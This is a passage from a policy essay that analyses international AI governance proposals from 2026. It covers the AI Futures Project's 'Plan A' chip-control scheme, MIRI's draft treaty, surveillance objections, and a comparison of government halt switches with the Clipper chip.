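The draft's role for the courts is easier to defend after the events of 2026. Officials would have had to convince a judge before stopping Fable 5, and it would have been harder for a secretary to punish a critic in the name of safety. The rule also suits a company that loses revenue whenever officials delay a model. Its main weakness is that courts can be slow. Lin took more than two weeks to issue an emergency ruling in the Pentagon case and over five months to decide it. A model that was helping people attack hospitals could do great damage in two weeks,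 and by the time a danger is imminent enough to prove in court, it may be too late to prevent it.

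## Plan A and international control of AI chips

Nothing in Anthropic's draft bill, the state laws or the White House Accord would stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model in China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China jointly control AI by controlling the chips. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended either with AI taking over or with a few people holding power over everyone else. *AI 2040* announced the new scenario, which the group called Plan A because it was "a recommendation, not a prediction".

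*AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander also wrote some of the text, but he explained in *Introducing Plan A* that he stayed off the list partly so that he could discuss the plan freely. He is not a neutral judge of the plan, because he has recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology it needs.

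### A deal between governments that expect cheating

Kokotajlo and his colleagues assumed that each government would cheat if it could. They began with the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them. The factories and their customers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and customers would also need permission to resell a chip.

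Officials would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and officials would trace many of the rest through sales records. The group estimated that the two countries could locate 98.5% of the chips. Owners would move these chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where auditors from the other country could check what the machines were doing. Operators would have to protect the machines against hackers, publish basic facts such as the size of each training run, and prove that they were running the code they claimed.

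Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either government halt their work at any time. If this technology was not ready, the data centres would have cruder kill switches. In 2003 Bill Hibbard had proposed inspections and chips that disabled themselves, but he did not suggest giving a rival government the power to disable them.

The two governments would also set a ceiling on how capable AI could become, and raise it at the same rate. Private companies would keep training and selling AI below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising it once AIs could match the most talented people, and researchers would use these AIs, under close guard, to work on alignment. Around 2040, if everyone was very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders would keep control of ordinary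 policy.

The group did not want the process to take much longer. It calculated that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of its chips and used them for a secret military project. Arms agreements also tend to break down. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the group saw a roughly 48% chance of its own agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Individually, the group's members gave Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

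Friedman objected that the scenario was a poor test of the plan because the group had assumed the political change the plan needs. The group did argue that China had a reason to agree, because it was losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But a country that is behind can also spy, build more chips or wait for its rival to make a mistake.

### Published algorithms and closed weights

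*AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, recommends "total research transparency". Companies would publish almost all their code, experiments and training methods. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centre. Information could leave at only about one megabyte a second, or 31 terabytes a year, and everything that left would go into a public database. Anyone could buy computing time in the data centre and run experiments on unfinished models.

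This is a more ambitious answer to the knowledge argument than the disclosure laws of 2025. Academics and rival firms could study the same evidence as officials and publish their criticisms, so officials would not have to understand AI unaided or rely on the companies they were regulating. Companies would also have less reason to race for a discovery that their competitors could copy immediately, but secret projects could copy it too. The group roughly guessed that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this system, compared with 47% if auditors filtered what left the site and 14% if researchers had to live there without outside contact.

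After 2030 the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but nobody would search for existing ones. The group reasoned that a terrorist needs far less computing power to strip the safeguards from a finished model than to train a new one from published code. Alexander doubted that the ban would prevent many releases, because a company that spends perhaps $10 billion training a model in 2030 may not want to give it away.

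But for individuals, published algorithms are a poor substitute for open-weight models. Anyone with a computer that can run an open-weight model can use it, while an algorithm for training a leading model is useful mainly to an organisation with thousands of licensed chips. In a reply to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors accepted that the deal could work without the ban.

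### Phones and laptops

The group estimated that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of that scale, and it used specialised AI chips. A government might conceivably enlist enough phones and computers, but not in secret. Alexander concluded in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

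The exemption might not last in its present form. If production of consumer hardware were on track to reach about twice its current level, the group would consider a cap with tradable permits, or a redesign of consumer chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, but an economic boom driven by AI could make this happen sooner.

Better algorithms would also weaken the exemption. A training method ten times as efficient would cut the necessary share of the world's devices to between 0.5% and 1%, and one a hundred times as efficient would cut it to between 0.05% and 0.1%. Under total research transparency, everyone would know the method. The group therefore wanted the two governments to limit algorithmic progress directly. Alexander admitted that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming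 interventions", which is another reason the plan has a deadline.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* wanted to go further and make it a serious crime to share advanced AI research with anyone who lacked a security clearance. A co-author replied that restricting speech was generally bad "for the usual reasons" and would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the idea if there was enough political support and a way to reduce the harm. The cypherpunks of the 1990s would have rejected such a restriction even under those conditions.

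### MIRI's draft agreement

The closest alternative came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

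| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI improves under supervision, with superintelligence around 2040. | All work that advances general AI stops until it is safe, possibly for decades. Current uses continue. |
| Threshold | A ceiling on what AI can do, which both governments raise together | A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with monitoring of smaller ones from 10^22 |
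| Chips | AI chips go to licensed data centres. Phones and laptops are exempt for now. | Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes to a monitored site. |
| Research | Public, with limits on algorithmic progress | Restrictions on dangerous research |
| Enforcement | Mutual audits, and a halt switch for each government | Chip tracking and inspections, with legal pressure on prohibited projects and disruption if that fails |

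MIRI's limit on training is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in California's law. Its limit on chips would affect much smaller organisations than those Plan A is mainly concerned with, since 16 H100s cost about $640,000 at the price Alexander gives. The two limits support each other, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations per second, would take roughly two years to reach 10^24. A member of the drafting team also expected the agreement to cover some of the desktop processors that Nvidia markets for AI, though a technical body would settle the definition.

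A ban can be stricter than a regulated race and still require less inspection of what AI companies do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues noted that governments could enforce a complete halt with declarations and visits to data centres, without seeing anyone's code. Plan A lets companies continue, so auditors have to know what is running. During a long halt, however, chips and algorithms may improve until a dangerous project fits in a small building, and the authorities would then have to search many more places. MIRI's team published a version of its draft treaty as an illustration on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares' 2025 book, and admitted in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that it was not well versed in international law.

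### The charge of a surveillance state

Alexander reported that several unnamed critics had called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to the taps on data centre networks that auditors would use to verify the deal. He also complained that "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces a passage in which he accused the group of favouring "de facto" nationalisation.

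The group replied that companies would stay private and that no central planner would run them. In the discussion below the edited response, one member described the plan's tradable permits as the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. The group first listed Krier's remark about elites as a misrepresentation, but withdrew that item two days later as too ambiguous. The withdrawal was sensible, because somebody would have to decide which algorithms were too dangerous, whether or not "elites" is a fair word for those people.

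Alexander, a psychiatrist, compared the chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers must register and admit inspectors, pharmacies must guard their stocks, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can consult. He said that the system causes tiresome paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but that a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. He thought AI chips would be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

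He estimated that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is. A footnote shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Source of the estimate | Percentile now | Percentile under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's published figure | 50th | 95th |
| His own first estimate | 40th | 75th |
| A chip expert he consulted | 20th | 95th |
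| Claude Fable, Anthropic's AI model | 60th | 97th |

All of them expected a large increase, but their estimates of how heavily the industry is already regulated differed by 40 points. The scale also measures inconvenience to companies rather than anyone's freedom.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories and big data centres but less well for hidden chips. A secret cluster might threaten a nuclear power, unlike a patient's hoard of Xanax, so both governments would have a strong reason to search for the missing 1.5%. Alexander himself pointed out that the ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and to drug cartels. AI chips are harder to make illegally than cocaine, which should keep the black market smaller, but existing chips are easy to move.

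### The rules of January 2026

Alexander's other main argument was that the Trump administration had already imposed similar rules in January 2026 and that hardly anyone had noticed. By his account, the rules require chipmakers to:

- identify their customers as thoroughly as a bank does, and show that those customers identify their own;
- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the American government;
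- certify the physical security of their customers' customers;
- send chips to an outside laboratory, which confirms that they are no more powerful than reported.

These rules show that a government hostile to most AI regulation will still track chips. But they were part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China, as Alexander also noted, which makes them a weaker precedent for Plan A than he implied. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* dates the start of that scheme to December 2025, when the administration opened a licensing route for Nvidia's H200. A company can avoid the export conditions by selling at home. Plan A would also cover domestic sales and add a halt switch.

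Alexander also noted that AI companies already monitor conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its staff had debated whether to report the killer's use of ChatGPT to the police. Alexander argued that Plan A would improve privacy because it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI. But under the group's own supplement, only models behind the frontier could run with true zero retention, and companies would have to log work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Users of the best models would therefore have less privacy than he suggested.

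He conceded three restrictions on freedom: much stricter regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and the end of new open-weight models. He called these "substantial" but said that none of them amounted to a surveillance state. He is mostly right about surveillance, because inspectors would watch factories and data centres, whereas Bostrom in 2019 imagined people wearing cameras around their necks.

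### Does the reply answer the concentration argument?

Alexander's answer to concerns about concentrated power is less convincing. He argued that without a deal, one company would probably win the race, and its government would then merge with it or take it over. A ceiling would give others time to catch up. The group predicted that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Published training records would also make it harder for a company to give its AI a secret loyalty. But a member of the group later acknowledged that most training data would stay in the closed database, where people could examine it only with the help of AIs.

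More companies would have powerful AI under this plan, but two governments would decide how powerful it could be. Alexander described the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The transparency supplement acknowledges that Washington and Beijing could keep secrets from everyone else if they colluded. In the Extropians' 1999 argument about suppressing nanotechnology, den Otter refused to trust the United States with unchecked power. Under Plan A, each government would check the other, which would help if one of them cheated but would not protect the citizens of either country if the two governments agreed.

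*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. The author who accepted that the deal could do without the open-weights ban conceded in reply that the deal might become more authoritarian, but argued that the alternatives were worse. Alexander also worried that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require companies to publish their algorithms. That danger is serious because registering chips would give officials power immediately, while the benefits of sharing would depend on their cooperation for years.

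The group told Krier that the president could already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports that claim. But Anthropic also sued the Pentagon and won part of its case. An American company whose chips stopped working because of a decision in Beijing would have no effective court to turn to.

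### The halt switch and the Clipper chip

Like the Clipper chip, a halt switch would build a government power into hardware that other people own. Clipper would have let officials listen to calls, whereas the switch would stop a machine without revealing what it was doing. Auditors might not need to see a model's weights either, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used while keeping the weights private.

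Plan A's safeguards against misuse are weaker than Clipper's, however. Clipper's two key-holding agencies would have had to cooperate before anyone could listen, whereas either government could halt the chips alone under Plan A. If each key-holder has a 5% chance of abusing its power, independently of the other, the chance of abuse is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) for Clipper and 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) for the halt switch, or 39 times as high. Plan A needs this arrangement because a cheating government could block a halt if both had to agree.

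Abuse of the switch would at least be obvious, because a company would know at once that its data centre had stopped, whereas people might never learn that officials had listened to their calls. Selective use is the harder problem, because a government that could stop individual machines could punish one firm and spare another. This is why Vitalik Buterin wanted any emergency shutdown to affect every machine at once.

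Clipper also failed partly because customers could buy encryption elsewhere. If the United States and China agreed on a halt switch, they would together control nearly every factory able to make a competing chip, and no volunteer could give one away as Philip Zimmermann gave away PGP. The lack of alternatives would also make a security flaw more dangerous. The flaw Matt Blaze found in Clipper in 1994 let users escape government access to their calls, but a hacker who found a similar flaw in the halt switch might be able to shut down AI that hospitals and power companies depended on.
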